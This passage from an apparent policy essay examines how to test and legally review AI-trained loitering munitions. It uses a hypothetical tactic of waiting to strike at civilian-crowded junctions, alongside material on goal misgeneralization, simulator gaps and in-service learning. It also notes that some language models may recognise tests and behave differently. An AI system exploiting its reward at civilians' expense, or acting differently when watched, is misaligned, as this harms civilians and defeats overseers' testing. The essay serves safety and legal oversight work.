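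Weapons testers could use the same technique by training simulated launcher crews against the frozen munitions and rewarding the crews whenever a dive lands close to civilians. The crews might well discover the decoy trick, and commanders would want to know about it before a real enemy worked it out.

### Unexpected routes to expected harms

In Go, the rules determine who has won, so the researchers never had to define a failure. Testers of most other systems must define one, and software engineers call this the test-oracle problem. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), for instance, begins its aircraft example by defining the event to search for, a near-collision. More searching does not solve this problem, because the search depends on the definition.

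All the methods described so far look for harms their users already expected (collisions, falls, failed tasks and lost games) and find unexpected ways these can happen. If nobody has defined a harm, the program gets no reward for finding it and has no criterion for keeping the missions in which it occurs.

Suppose that, in the original junction case, the testers run a search that always finds what it is set to look for.

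| Civilian traffic in the simulator? | What the search looks for | What it finds |
|---|---|---|
| No | Dives that hit anything but a launcher | Nothing |
| No | Dives with people within 50 metres | Nothing, because there are no people |
| Yes | Dives that hit anything but a launcher | Nothing, because every dive still hits a launcher |
| Yes | Dives with people within 50 metres | Strikes at busy junctions |

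Only the last search succeeds, and it is hardly necessary, because the original tactic is so common that a few random missions on busy roads would probably reveal it. The difficult step was adding the traffic and the measure of risk. Clever search is more useful for finding rare behaviour, such as any that remains after the engineers retrain the munitions.

Testers can search for a tactic they have not imagined by naming the harm it would cause. The law of war already identifies many such harms through its protections for civilians, hospitals, medical vehicles, and soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. A lawyer could turn these protections into a list within a week, and engineers could put each item into the simulator with a simple measure, such as the number of people within a certain distance of a dive. A search for people near a dive would find the junction tactic, the queue for fuel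 and any other tactic with the same effect.

Some harms are hard to express as a number. A count of people nearby captures only half of a proportionality judgement. Testers may not have thought of other harms at all. If the munitions regularly circled low over the same villages while they waited, farmers might stop going out to their fields. No dive would then land near a farmer, so a search for people near a dive would miss this harm.

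### Reading what the weapon did

Testers can also look at what the weapon does before deciding what would count as wrong. A computer sorts thousands of recorded missions into groups of similar ones, and people then read examples. Lee and colleagues sorted the near-collisions they had found by hand, into types such as sudden manoeuvres and badly timed climbs. They took these to the ACAS X developers, who could say which ones mattered.

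Testers should read a few missions from every group, including the common ones. Reading only the strangest missions would probably work for a tactic like the head-on gun attacks in the AlphaDogfight contest, but not for the junction tactic. Whenever the first two dives miss, two munitions remain and the launcher is still in view. This happens in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of missions, which is too many to look unusual. With ten groups, five missions from each and ten minutes per mission, the reading would take one person a little over eight hours.

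It also matters who reviews the recordings. A pilot may recognise a manoeuvre, and an operator may notice that the munitions took longer to attack than the manual suggests. A lawyer is more likely to ask who else would be on that stretch of road. None of them needs a rule that defines the problem in advance, but they need recordings that show the road.

When there are too many recordings for people to review, a language model could first read written logs of all 300,000 missions and describe in a sentence how the group chose when to attack. Unlike a fixed rule, an open question like this can reveal a strategy that nobody expected.

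A language model can give a fluent explanation that is wrong, so testers should check its explanations by experiment. If the explanation is that the munitions are waiting for junctions, they can move the junction a kilometre down the road in the simulator and see whether the dives move with it. They can also plant known tactics to measure how many the model misses. The logs still have to contain the right information. Given a list of coordinates without a road map, the model would have little chance of identifying junctions.

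### Comparing the weapon with doctrine

Every emergent strategy departs from what the designers expected, so testers can look for the departure itself. They write the expected behaviour as a simple program, run it and the trained policy in the same situations, and examine the missions in which the two differ.

Lee and colleagues built a search of this type to compare ACAS X with the older system, TCAS. The search program ran two copies of each encounter, one with each system, and earned points when one system allowed a near-collision that the other avoided. They searched from 2,700 starting positions, kept the ten best results from each, and found 28 cases in which ACAS X did worse. With the roles reversed, they found 39 in which TCAS did worse. Some of the cases arose because ACAS X is designed to warn pilots later to avoid unnecessary alerts, which occasionally leaves them too little time.

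For the munitions, the comparison program would need only one rule, to attack a launcher on sight. The trained policy would depart from that rule in the 36% of missions where the group is down to its last two munitions, and on the first day the testers would see the munitions wait. They would see this even in the original simulator with no traffic, because the comparison does not depend on a definition of harm. This is probably the method here most likely to have caught the junction tactic.

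The main drawback of comparing a weapon's policy with doctrine is that it produces too many differences. A force trains a weapon by optimization because it hopes for better tactics than its doctrine contains, so a good policy will depart from doctrine constantly, and someone has to sort the useful departures from the dangerous ones. Doctrine also leaves many choices to officers' judgement, and a comparison program can check only the parts that someone can write as code.

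### Proof and inspection

Formal verification can prove that a failure is impossible, which no search can do. Engineers describe the system mathematically and state a property, such as "the munition never dives inside a mapped town". A computer then tries to prove that the property holds in every situation the description allows. If the property fails, some methods can return a counterexample. Lee and colleagues explain that they did not rely on formal verification for ACAS X because the methods struggle with large and complicated systems, so engineers often have to simplify the model or check only part of the system.

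Proofs are more practical for a simple backup, such as a few lines of ordinary code that block any dive inside the town. Engineers can prove that the code will block these dives whatever the policy commands, which protects people there even from strategies that nobody has discovered. But the proof covers only the stated property and relies on an accurate mathematical description. It would not cover a crossroads outside the town, and it would not help if the map were out of date or the navigation system reported the wrong position.

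Trying to prove that a policy behaves as expected can also reveal a tactic. Engineers could state that a munition dives within thirty seconds of identifying a launcher. Using a simplified model of the policy, the checker might give them a specific case to investigate, in which two munitions are left and a launcher is in full view, but neither munition dives.

The remaining option is to look inside the network. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two boards, one containing a ring and one where a single changed stone broke it. The activity was similar in the early layers, but at layer 26 a few groups of units responded very differently. Training KataGo to resist the attack changed the same units. This is useful evidence about where the weakness lies, but the researchers already knew which positions to compare because the adversary had found them.

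It would be more valuable to find something suspicious before anyone knows of a problem. If part of the munitions' network responded to the distance to the next junction, an engineer would have good reason to ask why a weapon needs that information. The engineer could find this response even if the simulator contained no buses. But they would have to compare the network's activity near junctions with its activity on the open road, and would need some reason to try that comparison among thousands of others.

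## Do results from simulation hold on the battlefield?

Most of the tests described so far take place in a simulator, because live trials are too slow to run in the numbers needed. The simulation-to-reality gap is the difference between how a system behaves in a simulator and how it behaves in the world. Every simulator leaves something out, which can hide a tactic the system would use in the field or produce one that works only in that simulator.

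### False alarms and misses

A warning about a tactic is a false alarm if the tactic exploits a flaw in the simulator and fails in the field. For example, the characters that rode on boxes in OpenAI's hide-and-seek game relied on a quirk of simulated physics, and real robots could not copy them. Simulation can also miss a tactic that depends on something the simulator leaves out, because that tactic appears only in the field.

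In the road-junction case, testers can see the tactic in simulation but not the harm. The munitions wait for junctions in the simulator and would do the same in the field, but the simulator doesn't include anyone who could be harmed.

A false alarm can still matter on the battlefield, because engineers freeze the policy before fielding and the weapon keeps using a tactic even where another would score higher. Suppose the simulator sets the chance of hitting a moving launcher at 0.4, but the true chance is 0.8. For the last munition, attacking at once would then be worth 0.8 × 10 − 1 = 7 points, more than the 6.4 points for waiting. Munitions trained on the wrong figure would still wait for junctions, destroying fewer launchers and endangering civilians. The waiting would disappear if engineers corrected the figure and retrained the munitions. A reviewer should therefore not dismiss a tactic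 as a simulator error until the engineers have fixed the simulator, retrained the weapon and checked that the tactic has gone.

### Sensors on the X-62A

Simulators often give the software the exact position and speed of everything nearby, as the AlphaDogfight simulator did. Real cameras and radars are less accurate, and this difference can produce a tactic that doesn't appear in any simulation. Suppose engineers program the munitions to attack only when the tracking software reports high confidence. With perfect simulated sensors, confidence is always high and the munitions attack at once. In the field, dust and motion blur make a moving launcher harder to track, so the munitions hold fire until it slows down, often at a junction.

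After AlphaDogfight, DARPA moved to real aircraft with the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly with a safety pilot on board. In December 2022, software from four developers flew it against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons. In DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), the programme manager reported no major problems but mentioned "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without describing them.

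In September 2023 the AI-piloted X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour, and the safety pilots never had to switch off the AI during the dogfights, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). Officials declined to say how often the AI won (Defense News, 2024).

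The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights, so the flights did not all test the same software. Even if they had, 21 flights without a failure would still be consistent with a failure rate of up to 13%. The number of changed lines doesn't measure how wrong the simulator was, because the team may have made many of the changes for other reasons.

The flights also did not test the near-collisions that had worked well in simulation. The developers of the AlphaDogfight winner had not yet trained it to follow the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). The X-62A flew nose-to-nose engagements with the aircraft 2,000 feet apart, compared with 100 feet in some simulator passes.

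The AI also didn't have to find its opponent. Gregory Search, a US Air Force test pilot, explains in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (2025) that the data about the other aircraft came from that aircraft, not from the X-62A's own sensors. Fewer than 100 numbers may be enough to convey such data, whereas real sensors can produce megabits every second. In combat, warning receivers report threats that aren't there, and infrared trackers lose aircraft against the sky.

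An enemy may also block satellite navigation. The aircraft then has to estimate its position from its own movements, with an error that often grows by 0.8 nautical miles an hour or more. At that rate, the error reaches about 740 metres after half an hour, which could let a munition dive into a mapped town despite the code meant to prevent it.

### Physics and the racing drones

A simulator with simplified physics can produce tactics that would fail in the field. For example, it might let a munition dive almost vertically at full speed, which would break a real munition's wings. Simplified physics can also hide tactics that would appear in the field. If the simulator has no wind, the batteries seldom run low, so testers will rarely see what the munitions do when power is short.

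Engineers can at least measure and correct errors in a simulator's physics. Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, learned to fly in a simulator and then won 15 of 25 races against three human champions on a real course (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023, *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning*).

Simulation alone was not enough, so the researchers flew the drone on the course for about 50 seconds while external cameras recorded its exact position. They compared these records with the simulator's predictions and the drone's own position estimates, built the errors into the simulator, and trained the policy further. In simulation, Swift and three other control methods all completed the course under ideal conditions. When the researchers added realistic aerodynamics or sensor noise, Swift still finished, but none of the other three completed a single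 lap. The comparison favoured Swift because only Swift had learned from the real flights. The other methods did better when the researchers gave them the same data on sensor noise, but they still could not complete the course reliably.

A racing team can collect data on the course before the race, but a weapons developer can seldom do this on the battlefield. Even Swift's corrections applied to only one drone on one course, and Kaufmann and colleagues warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes. The drone in *On Your Own* (2025) outperformed professional pilots in an arena with position-tracking equipment, but was only competitive with a champion in an arena without it.

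Four of Swift's ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. The policy received no information about an opponent, and the crash penalty in training covered only hitting a gate or leaving the permitted area. The researchers could not have seen these collisions in solo time trials, however many they flew.

*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes a racing drone that beat three human champions in a knockout tournament in April 2025. Its real lap times closely matched the simulator's averages, but its crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not accurately reproduce the drone's errors in estimating its position from camera images. The most reliable version completed 38 of 43 real flights, close to its rate of about 90% in simulation. However, most of its real mishaps came from development or hardware problems, so the two figures probably agree partly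 by chance. A simulator may likewise predict a weapon's hit rate correctly but be wrong about how the weapon fails.

### The enemy and civilians

Simulated enemies often follow a script. If the simulated launcher crews never shoot back, the munitions may learn to circle low in full view, where real crews would soon shoot them down. Testing against a scripted enemy can also miss a weakness that a patient opponent would exploit.

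Drone racing provides a mild example of how lap times alone can point to the wrong winner. At the Abu Dhabi championship in January 2026, TII Racing's autonomous drone set the fastest lap but lost the best-of-nine final to Minchan Kim, a South Korean pilot. *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi* (Dajani, 2026) reports that Kim waited for the drone to make a mistake. With the score at four wins each, the drone hit a gate, according to Fast Company Middle East.

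Civilians are harder to simulate than enemies, and developers may leave them out altogether. In *Designing Lawful Military AI*, Assaad and Dorsey (2025) point out that battlefields differ in terrain, population and how many civilians pass through. They consider it almost impossible to assemble data that covers every aspect of a battlefield.

Adding traffic to the simulator helps only if the simulated people behave as people do in a war. Engineers might use peacetime traffic counts, in which the junctions are busy and the side roads are empty. With munitions circling overhead, drivers may abandon their cars and shelter under a bridge. A week later, refugees may fill the side roads. A policy that learned to avoid busy junctions could then move its attacks to the side roads, which were empty in the simulator but are now crowded.

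### Communications and friendly forces

Many simulators deliver every message instantly, which can hide how often a tactic will occur. The munitions rely on messages from each other to track how many are left. If the enemy jammed these messages and each munition then counted only itself, all four would behave like the last one left and wait for a junction from the start. Since the launcher reaches a junction in 80% of missions, the share of missions with a strike at a junction would rise from 29% to 80%. Several munitions might also dive at once.

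Real military trials often go wrong in simpler ways. In July 2025, a US Navy drone boat stalled during a test off California. While officials tried to fix a software problem, a second drone boat hit it and vaulted over its deck, Reuters reported that August. TechCentral.ie's *Software glitches plague US Navy drone programme* (2025) reports that communication failures and human error also contributed to problems in the trials. More than a dozen boats had malfunctioned in an exercise in May 2025, according to dev.ua's *Miltech startup Anduril's autonomous weapon fails in combat testing*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report.

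In November 2025, one of Anduril's Altius drones fell 8,000 feet to the ground during a US Air Force test in Florida, and a second crashed in another test soon afterwards. DroneXL (2025), which describes both crashes, also says that Altius drones failed against Russian electronic warfare in combat.

These episodes show that systems ready enough to be tested can still fail in live conditions. They provide little evidence about detecting emergent strategies, because a drone crash is hard to miss, while a munition that waits a few minutes before hitting its target could pass the same trial.

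Simulations also often leave out friendly forces. Soldiers often hold road junctions, so the munitions' tactic could kill a friendly patrol as easily as the passengers on a bus. The best-known example of a weapon failing around friendly forces is Patriot, an American air defence system. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules for classifying targets, so it was not a learning system. But in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, it operated in conditions that its testing had not reproduced, and it shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three people.

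On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery destroyed a British Tornado jet that was returning to its base in Kuwait. The software had classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a type that homes in on radar. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification rules covered missiles from all over the world and were too broad for the threat from Iraq. The crew's training had concentrated on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they lacked a full picture of the aircraft around them. On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 after the system misclassified it as a ballistic missile.

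In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in Iraq. Patriot had been prepared for heavy missile attacks, but it engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot fire units. The board estimated that this gave Patriot millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very unlikely error could lead to deaths. Part of the problem was already known from training exercises, where the electronic system for identifying friendly aircraft had worked poorly.

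### Learning the wrong goal

At the road junction, the munitions pursue the goal that the engineers rewarded. But a trained system may remain capable in new surroundings while appearing to pursue something other than its training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) calls this goal misgeneralization.

Researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved it, the character still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and generally ignored the coin. Going right and going to the coin had earned the same reward throughout training, so tests in the original levels could not distinguish the two goals.

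In another of their games, the character was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were scarce in training. When they were plentiful, the character collected them all before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them. A weapon could develop a similar habit. If following supply trucks leads the munitions to launchers in the simulator, they may learn to follow supply trucks. In a country where similar trucks deliver food, the munitions might spend most of their flight following food deliveries.

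According to Digital Watch's *Article 36 reviews and emerging technologies* (2018), Martin Hagström of the Swedish Defence Research Agency told a 2018 meeting that autonomous systems soon become unpredictable outside their "design space", the context they were built for. The CoinRun results suggest that failure outside this space can also look like success to a casual observer, because the program remained consistent and competent outside its usual levels.

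Success rates can be misleading without a baseline. In *CoinRun* (2023), a program trained in the usual way collected the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline program collected it in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained program was better at avoiding monsters and lava. Testers who want to know whether a weapon pursues its intended goal should therefore compare it with one that ignores that goal.

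Goal misgeneralization is easier to detect than the junction tactic in one respect. A system that pursues the wrong goal earns a low reward in the new surroundings, which testers can measure. Munitions that use the junction tactic earn a high reward everywhere, because civilians don't affect the reward.

### Varying and checking the simulator

In domain randomization, engineers vary the simulator's settings during training so that the policy has to cope with a range of conditions. For most versions of their policy, Bahnam and colleagues varied most of the drone's physical properties, such as its drag and motor response, by 40% or more. On the drone's fastest real lap, the forces on it differed substantially from those in the basic model, but it stayed under control. But in Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, the method that relied on domain randomization was one of the three that could not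 finish a lap. How well randomization works therefore depends heavily on what engineers vary and by how much.

Varied training can also help a program learn the intended goal. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels, the program became much more likely to pursue it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a program that trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level and then found them anywhere. Langosco and colleagues had less encouraging results with a maze. A program trained to reach cheese near the upper right corner kept heading for that corner until they spread the cheese over quite a large area.

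All these researchers knew which feature to vary. Randomization changes only what is already in the simulator. If the simulator has no buses, engineers could vary the wind, the camera noise and the speed of the launchers in a million missions, and no bus would appear in any of them.

Engineers validate a simulator by comparing its predictions with real-world measurements. According to Dantas and colleagues, more of what an agent learns in simulation transfers to the real world when the simulator models aircraft, sensors and weapons accurately. They also note that real data are scarce, costly and, in defence, often classified.

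Testers should compare behaviour as well as performance. The simulator predicts that the munitions will be down to their last two, and start waiting, in 36% of missions. That would be about 18 of 50 live flights, but chance alone could easily produce anything from 11 to 25. A result in this range would not contradict the simulator, although the true rate could be well above or below 36%. If the munitions waited in 40 flights, the engineers would know that something was wrong, perhaps with the messages between the munitions.

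### Real hardware and live trials

Hardware-in-the-loop testing connects the weapon's real computer, and sometimes its sensors, to a simulated world. It can expose delays and faulty connections that a pure software simulation would miss. The X-62A teams did this testing after software simulation and before flight. But the surroundings are still simulated, so a camera will record a bus on the road only if someone has included one in the simulation.

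Live trials remove more of the simplifications, and armed forces are carrying out ambitious ones. *New CCA aircraft could reshape how pilots conduct air missions* (Udinmwen, July 2026) reported that an uncrewed US Air Force fighter had fired a real air-to-air missile. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, September 2026) described a trial in which a Swedish drone chose its own target and hit it. The drone relied on a map drawn by people, so the result may not apply where nobody has prepared one.

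A conventional live trial would be little better than the simulator at revealing the danger of the junction tactic. Test ranges keep civilians away, so the munitions would wait until the launcher reached a junction on the range, and the report would again record a hit that harmed no civilians.

Testers could instead fly the munitions over ordinary roads with the warheads removed and the dive disabled, using a military truck to stand in for the launcher. The software would record when and where it would have attacked, and cameras would show who was there. This would test the munitions around real traffic without risking a strike, but it would not reproduce wartime traffic or an enemy's response.

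A test is informative only if the weapon behaves in it as it would in use. Some large language models can recognise when they are being tested and may behave differently. If a weapon contains such a model, good behaviour in trials is weaker evidence that it will behave well in combat.

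## When does a changed weapon need a new review?

A test result applies only to the version of the software that engineers tested. If the loitering munitions pass their legal review in January and run different software in June, the lawyer has approved a version that the force no longer uses. Forces have good reasons to change the software, because an enemy who is losing launchers will look for new ways to protect them.

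Article 36 requires a review of "new" weapons. According to *Legal reviews of in situ learning in autonomous weapons* (2023), states that conduct reviews generally treat a modified weapon as new if the change affects its behaviour in a way that may matter legally. It can be hard to tell whether a change to a trained weapon has had such an effect.

### How the software changes

In-service learning is learning that continues after a force has fielded the weapon. Suppose each munition transmits a record of its flight before it dives, and a ground station uses these records to adjust the policy for the next launch. The new version may fly before any engineer or lawyer has reviewed it. Stations in different places use records from different fights, so the force may soon have several versions of the weapon.

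Engineers can also retrain the policy on data from the combat zone. They use recordings of recent missions to update the simulator, train the policy again and send out the new version. This version stays fixed until the next retraining, so it can be tested before troops receive it.

Supplier updates that seem unrelated to tactics, such as a new tracking program for the camera, can also change the weapon's tactics even if the policy stays the same. For example, if the new program reports high confidence less often, munitions that attack only at high confidence will follow a launcher for longer before they dive.

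### One changed number

Launcher crews might respond to the munitions by driving faster. Recordings from the theatre then show that a dive hits a moving launcher 35% of the time instead of 40%. The engineers enter the new figure in the original simulator, change nothing else and retrain.

With three munitions left, attacking at once is now worth 7.08 points on average and waiting for a junction is worth 7.10, so the new policy waits where the old one attacked. The table below shows the best policy for three hit rates.

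| Chance of hitting a moving launcher | Munitions left when the group waits | Missions with a strike at a junction | Dives that hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1 or 2 | 29% | 48% |
| 35% | 1, 2 or 3 | 52% | 55% |
| 30% | Any number | 80% | 90% |

A change of five percentage points in one input nearly doubles the share of missions with a strike at a junction. The record of changes would list the input change as a single corrected figure. Anyone who checked only the weapon's accuracy would see an improvement, because more of the dives hit as the tactic spreads.

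The old test results do not carry over to the new policy, because the limits inferred from clean missions apply only if the software is unchanged. Testers could give the old results some weight if they had good reason to think both versions behave alike, but they would need new tests to establish that. The new tactic in this example can be worked out with a calculator, which is not possible for a network with millions of weights.

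### Which changes count

The ICRC requires a new review if a change in a weapon's functioning affects how it selects or engages targets. The retrained munitions meet this test, since the timing of a dive is part of the engagement. The ICRC considers weapons that keep changing after activation potentially indiscriminate by nature, and repeated reviews would not make an indiscriminate weapon lawful.

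According to Buchan, a weapon needs a new review after a "material change", and reviewers must decide case by case whether one has occurred. Software that defends a state's own computer networks needs a new review if programmers modify it to attack the enemy's networks, but a drone does not need one if engineers make it smaller and lighter to save fuel. Buchan concludes that weapons using AI do not need continuous review.

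The drone example is less clear-cut than it looks. Lighter munitions could stay in the air longer and wait for a hidden launcher to come out again, which might raise the chance of catching it at a junction from 0.8 to 0.9. If engineers then retrained the policy with the new figure, the group would wait for a junction even with all four munitions left. Buchan could reply that the retraining is the material change, but someone would still have to notice that the retraining changed the tactic.

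The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, requires a new review for "significant changes" but not for minor ones that don't alter operational effects. Vestner and Borgesano recommend this standard for AI in a Lieber Institute post, but admit that significant and minor changes are hard to distinguish in practice.

British policy, which Buchan quotes, is broader and requires further review after "any change" in a system's use or capability. That could cover moving the munitions from an empty desert to a city, even with no change to their code. Buchan adds that a state must review an unchanged weapon again if the state's legal obligations change, for example when it joins a new treaty.

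Australia goes furthest. The Australian Department of Defence requires a legal review of any "materially modified" weapon before it enters service. Its 2024 guide says it will extend reviews of autonomous weapons across their whole life, including while they are in use. Buchan rejects this approach, but the two positions may differ less in practice than they seem to, because reviewers can't identify material changes to a trained weapon unless someone keeps checking it.

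Engineers could automate the checking and call in a lawyer only when behaviour changes. After each update, they would run the old and new versions in the same simulated situations and list the decisions on which the two differ. At the new hit rate of 35%, the first dive misses in 65% of missions, leaving three munitions. The old version then dives, while the new one waits. Three missions would have a 96% chance of including at least one such disagreement. This takes far less work than repeating every test, but it shows only that the munitions now wait more often, so someone still has to ask who else is at the junction.

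### Optimizing and modifying

The paper on in situ learning deals with the hardest case, a weapon that learns during operations. To review it only once, before fielding, reviewers would have to anticipate everything it might encounter, every change its software might make in response, and whether each change would be lawful. According to the paper, this is unlikely to be feasible for any but the most tightly constrained systems.

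It therefore separates optimizing from modifying. A weapon optimizes if it gets better at pursuing a fixed goal. For example, a system built to locate and shoot targets may learn to aim slightly ahead of a moving one. This changes its method but not its goal. Modification is a more extensive change that does more than improve efficiency.

This distinction alone would exempt the junction tactic from review. The munitions' goal is to destroy launchers at low cost, and waiting for a junction serves that goal, so a weapon that learned the tactic in service would count only as more efficient. Most emergent engagement strategies would also be exempt, because they arise from optimizing toward a fixed goal.

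The paper avoids this result by adding a legal condition. Learning can go without further review only if it does not increase the risk of behaviour that the law forbids. For example, a locate-and-shoot system must not learn to attack targets closer to civilians than the original review considered, even if doing so would make it more likely to destroy those targets. Learning that increases the risk to civilians, or changes the type of risk, requires a new review. Under this fuller definition, the junction tactic counts as a modification even though the goal has stayed the same. This is correct, because the law protects the people at the junction whatever the software's goal is.

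Applying the condition is harder. The simulator used in the original review contained no civilians, so the lawyer never considered how close to civilians the munitions would strike. Even with a proper figure for that distance, the weapon would need some way to measure it, and munitions trained to recognise launchers may not recognise a civilian bus.

A limit on distance could also miss a change in frequency. When the hit rate falls from 40% to 35%, junction strikes become much more common, but no strike need be closer to civilians than before. The original review should therefore record both how often the weapon strikes near civilians and how close those strikes are.

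### Covering what the weapon might learn

The paper's other main requirement is that each review cover the weapon's present behaviour and any behaviour it might reasonably adopt before the next review. Reviewers must be sufficiently certain that the weapon will not behave in any other way before then.

For the road-junction munitions, a reviewer could meet this requirement exactly. The best policy stays the same as long as the chance of hitting a moving launcher is between 36% and 45%. If a ground station may adjust its estimate of that chance by at most one percentage point a week, starting from 40%, the tactic cannot change for four weeks. A reviewer could approve the munitions for four weeks and review them again before the fifth week.

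Engineers cannot read a comparable safe range directly from a neural network. They can limit how far the weights move each week, but even a small change may have a large effect on behaviour. They could instead let 100 copies of the weapon learn in a simulator for the equivalent of a month, each from a different series of fights, and test what the copies have learned. Even if none developed a harmful tactic and the simulated fights resembled real ones, up to 3% of weapons learning in the field could still develop one, according to the 3/n rule.

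Engineers can narrow what the weapon can learn by locking part of its software, such as the code that forbids dives inside a mapped town. The paper also quotes the weapons-law scholar William Boothby, who would accept a weapon that learns to recognise civilians more reliably but not one that learns to loosen limits based on targeting law. His rule is sensible but would be easy to misapply to the munitions, because holding fire more often makes them look more restrained. A monitor looking for looser limits might therefore record the junction tactic as an improvement.

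### Is a review after fielding too late?

Many writers on learning weapons favour repeated reviews after fielding. In an earlier article, also called *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2021), Vestner and Rossi describe growing support for "runtime verifications", or checks on a system while it operates. A regulator would first certify the weapon for a limited set of scenarios, accepting that the tests were incomplete. Developers would then monitor the weapon continuously and report to the regulator, who could re-evaluate it and order corrections. The ICRC's *Legal reviews of weapons, means and methods of warfare involving artificial intelligence* (2019) likewise treats monitoring as part of how states set limits on such weapons.

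The objection is that Article 36 exists to keep unlawful weapons off the battlefield, so the review should come before use. If reviewers examine a learned tactic only after the weapon has used it, the force has been fighting with an unreviewed weapon.

In the road-junction example, even a monitor that works as planned could detect the change too late to prevent harm. Suppose the monitor records where every strike falls, and learning has raised the share of missions with a junction strike from 29% to 52%. With a 5% false-alarm rate, it needs about 26 missions to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. By then, about 14 missions would have included a junction strike, compared with the 8 that the original tests predicted.

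The paper on in situ learning accepts the objection but argues that a series of reviews can satisfy Article 36 if each one also covers the learning that may follow it. The weapon may keep learning, but only within the limits that the last review covered. Monitoring checks whether it has stayed within those limits, and if it has not, the weapon should stop and prompt an operator for instructions.

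Staged release strengthens the reply because it makes in-service learning work like a series of ordinary updates. The ground station could keep learning while the munitions fly with the approved version. The learned version would run alongside without controlling anything, and engineers would compare its choices with those of the approved one. If they found no worrying difference, the force could issue the new version to a few units in an area without civilians, and then more widely. Each stage would begin only after its own review.

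Staged release slows adaptation, and fast adaptation is a large part of the reason for letting a weapon learn in the field. A commander whose munitions have stopped working will not want to wait for a comparison and a trial. Someone must also collect the records under fire, and the paper raises the question of whether reviewers could get access to the weapons and the necessary expertise in combat. It mentions research on weapons that log their own changes and alert users when a new review may be necessary. Such a log would be useful if it recorded changes in behaviour, but a lawyer could learn nothing from a list of altered weights.

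### Updates within hours

At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed a scenario in which an enemy puts tyres on tanks so that the sensors of autonomous weapons no longer recognise them as military objectives. The force using the weapons responds with a software update. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, by the US Army lawyers Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, uses this scenario to argue that forces will sometimes have to update such weapons within hours.

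The update might be harmless, or it might train the weapon to treat a heap of tyres as a sign of a tank. Farmers use old tyres to weigh down the plastic sheets over animal feed, and lorries carry hundreds of them at a time. The update would require a new review under the ICRC's test because it changes how the weapon selects targets, even if the update is urgently needed.

A US Army weapon needs a new legal opinion if soldiers' modifications substantially change its intended use or anticipated effects. One office, the National Security Law Division, normally handles these reviews. McKee and Colclough call this a single point of failure that cannot keep up with innovation at the front, and they suggest three reforms. Lawyers in front-line units could do preliminary reviews and send them upward for final approval. Commanders and lawyers in the theatre could review modifications to a weapon whose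 basic version headquarters has already approved. The central office could set up a board to fast-track urgent cases, with AI software to sort them.

Giving the theatre authority over modifications is the most promising of these ideas, provided the first review states which modifications it covers. For the munitions, headquarters could approve retraining for any hit rate between 36% and 45% and require a new review outside that range. A lawyer in the theatre could apply that rule in minutes. Without it, the lawyer would have to judge the effects of the retraining, and Buchan warns that commanders and their legal advisers may lack the technical knowledge to review AI in the field. The sorting software would have a weakness if it relied on descriptions of each change, because it would probably give a low priority to one corrected figure.

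Vestner and Borgesano report that Germany already reviews its cyber tools as it plans each operation, and they think this approach could suit AI. The approach fits a tool built for a single target better than a weapon that thousands of soldiers will use.

The problem is most pressing in Ukraine. In April 2026 the ICRC brought together legal advisers, military practitioners and technical experts in Kyiv to discuss, among other things, how reviews can remain effective when developers continually update systems, according to HLS PILAC, a Harvard Law School research programme on armed conflict.

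### Advisers inside firms

Wood and Hamilton doubt that cutting bureaucracy will solve the problem, because testing a learning system can take longer than building the next version. If a supplier produces a version every week and the tests and review take four weeks, the supplier will have built four newer versions by the time each one is approved. If the review begins only when the weapon is ready for use, any defect it finds may also require engineers to redo every later version built on the same foundation.

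In September 2026 Wood and Hamilton proposed that the United States and other NATO countries place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms. The advisers would offer advice when the company wanted it and would have no power to approve or block anything. Review would run alongside development instead of coming at the end. Wood and Hamilton expect this to speed up legal review, policy approval and testing, but they do not present it as a complete solution.

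The proposal would have helped in the road-junction case. An adviser working alongside the engineers could have asked about the missing traffic while it was still easy to add, and would not have had to request raw records from a company that considered them trade secrets.

But a firm under pressure to deliver can choose not to ask for advice, and is most likely to skip it when the answer might cause a delay. Advisers who work with the engineers every day may also come to share their assumptions. The state still has to reach its own legal conclusion, preferably through someone who did not help design the weapon. An adviser in the supplier's office also will not see what a ground station near the front has learned unless the force sends its records back.

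## What testing do military rules require, and is it done?

Engineers at a defence firm are more likely to run a test if a rule requires it than if an adviser suggests it. US Directive 3000.09 sets out detailed rules for testing autonomous weapons, several of which could expose an emergent tactic. The rule that addresses such tactics most directly is only five words long, and the directive doesn't explain it.

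### What the American directive requires

The Department of Defense requires enough testing to give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will function as anticipated in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The weapon must complete each attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must break off the attack or get input from an operator. It must also be robust enough to keep failures rare and limit the damage they do.

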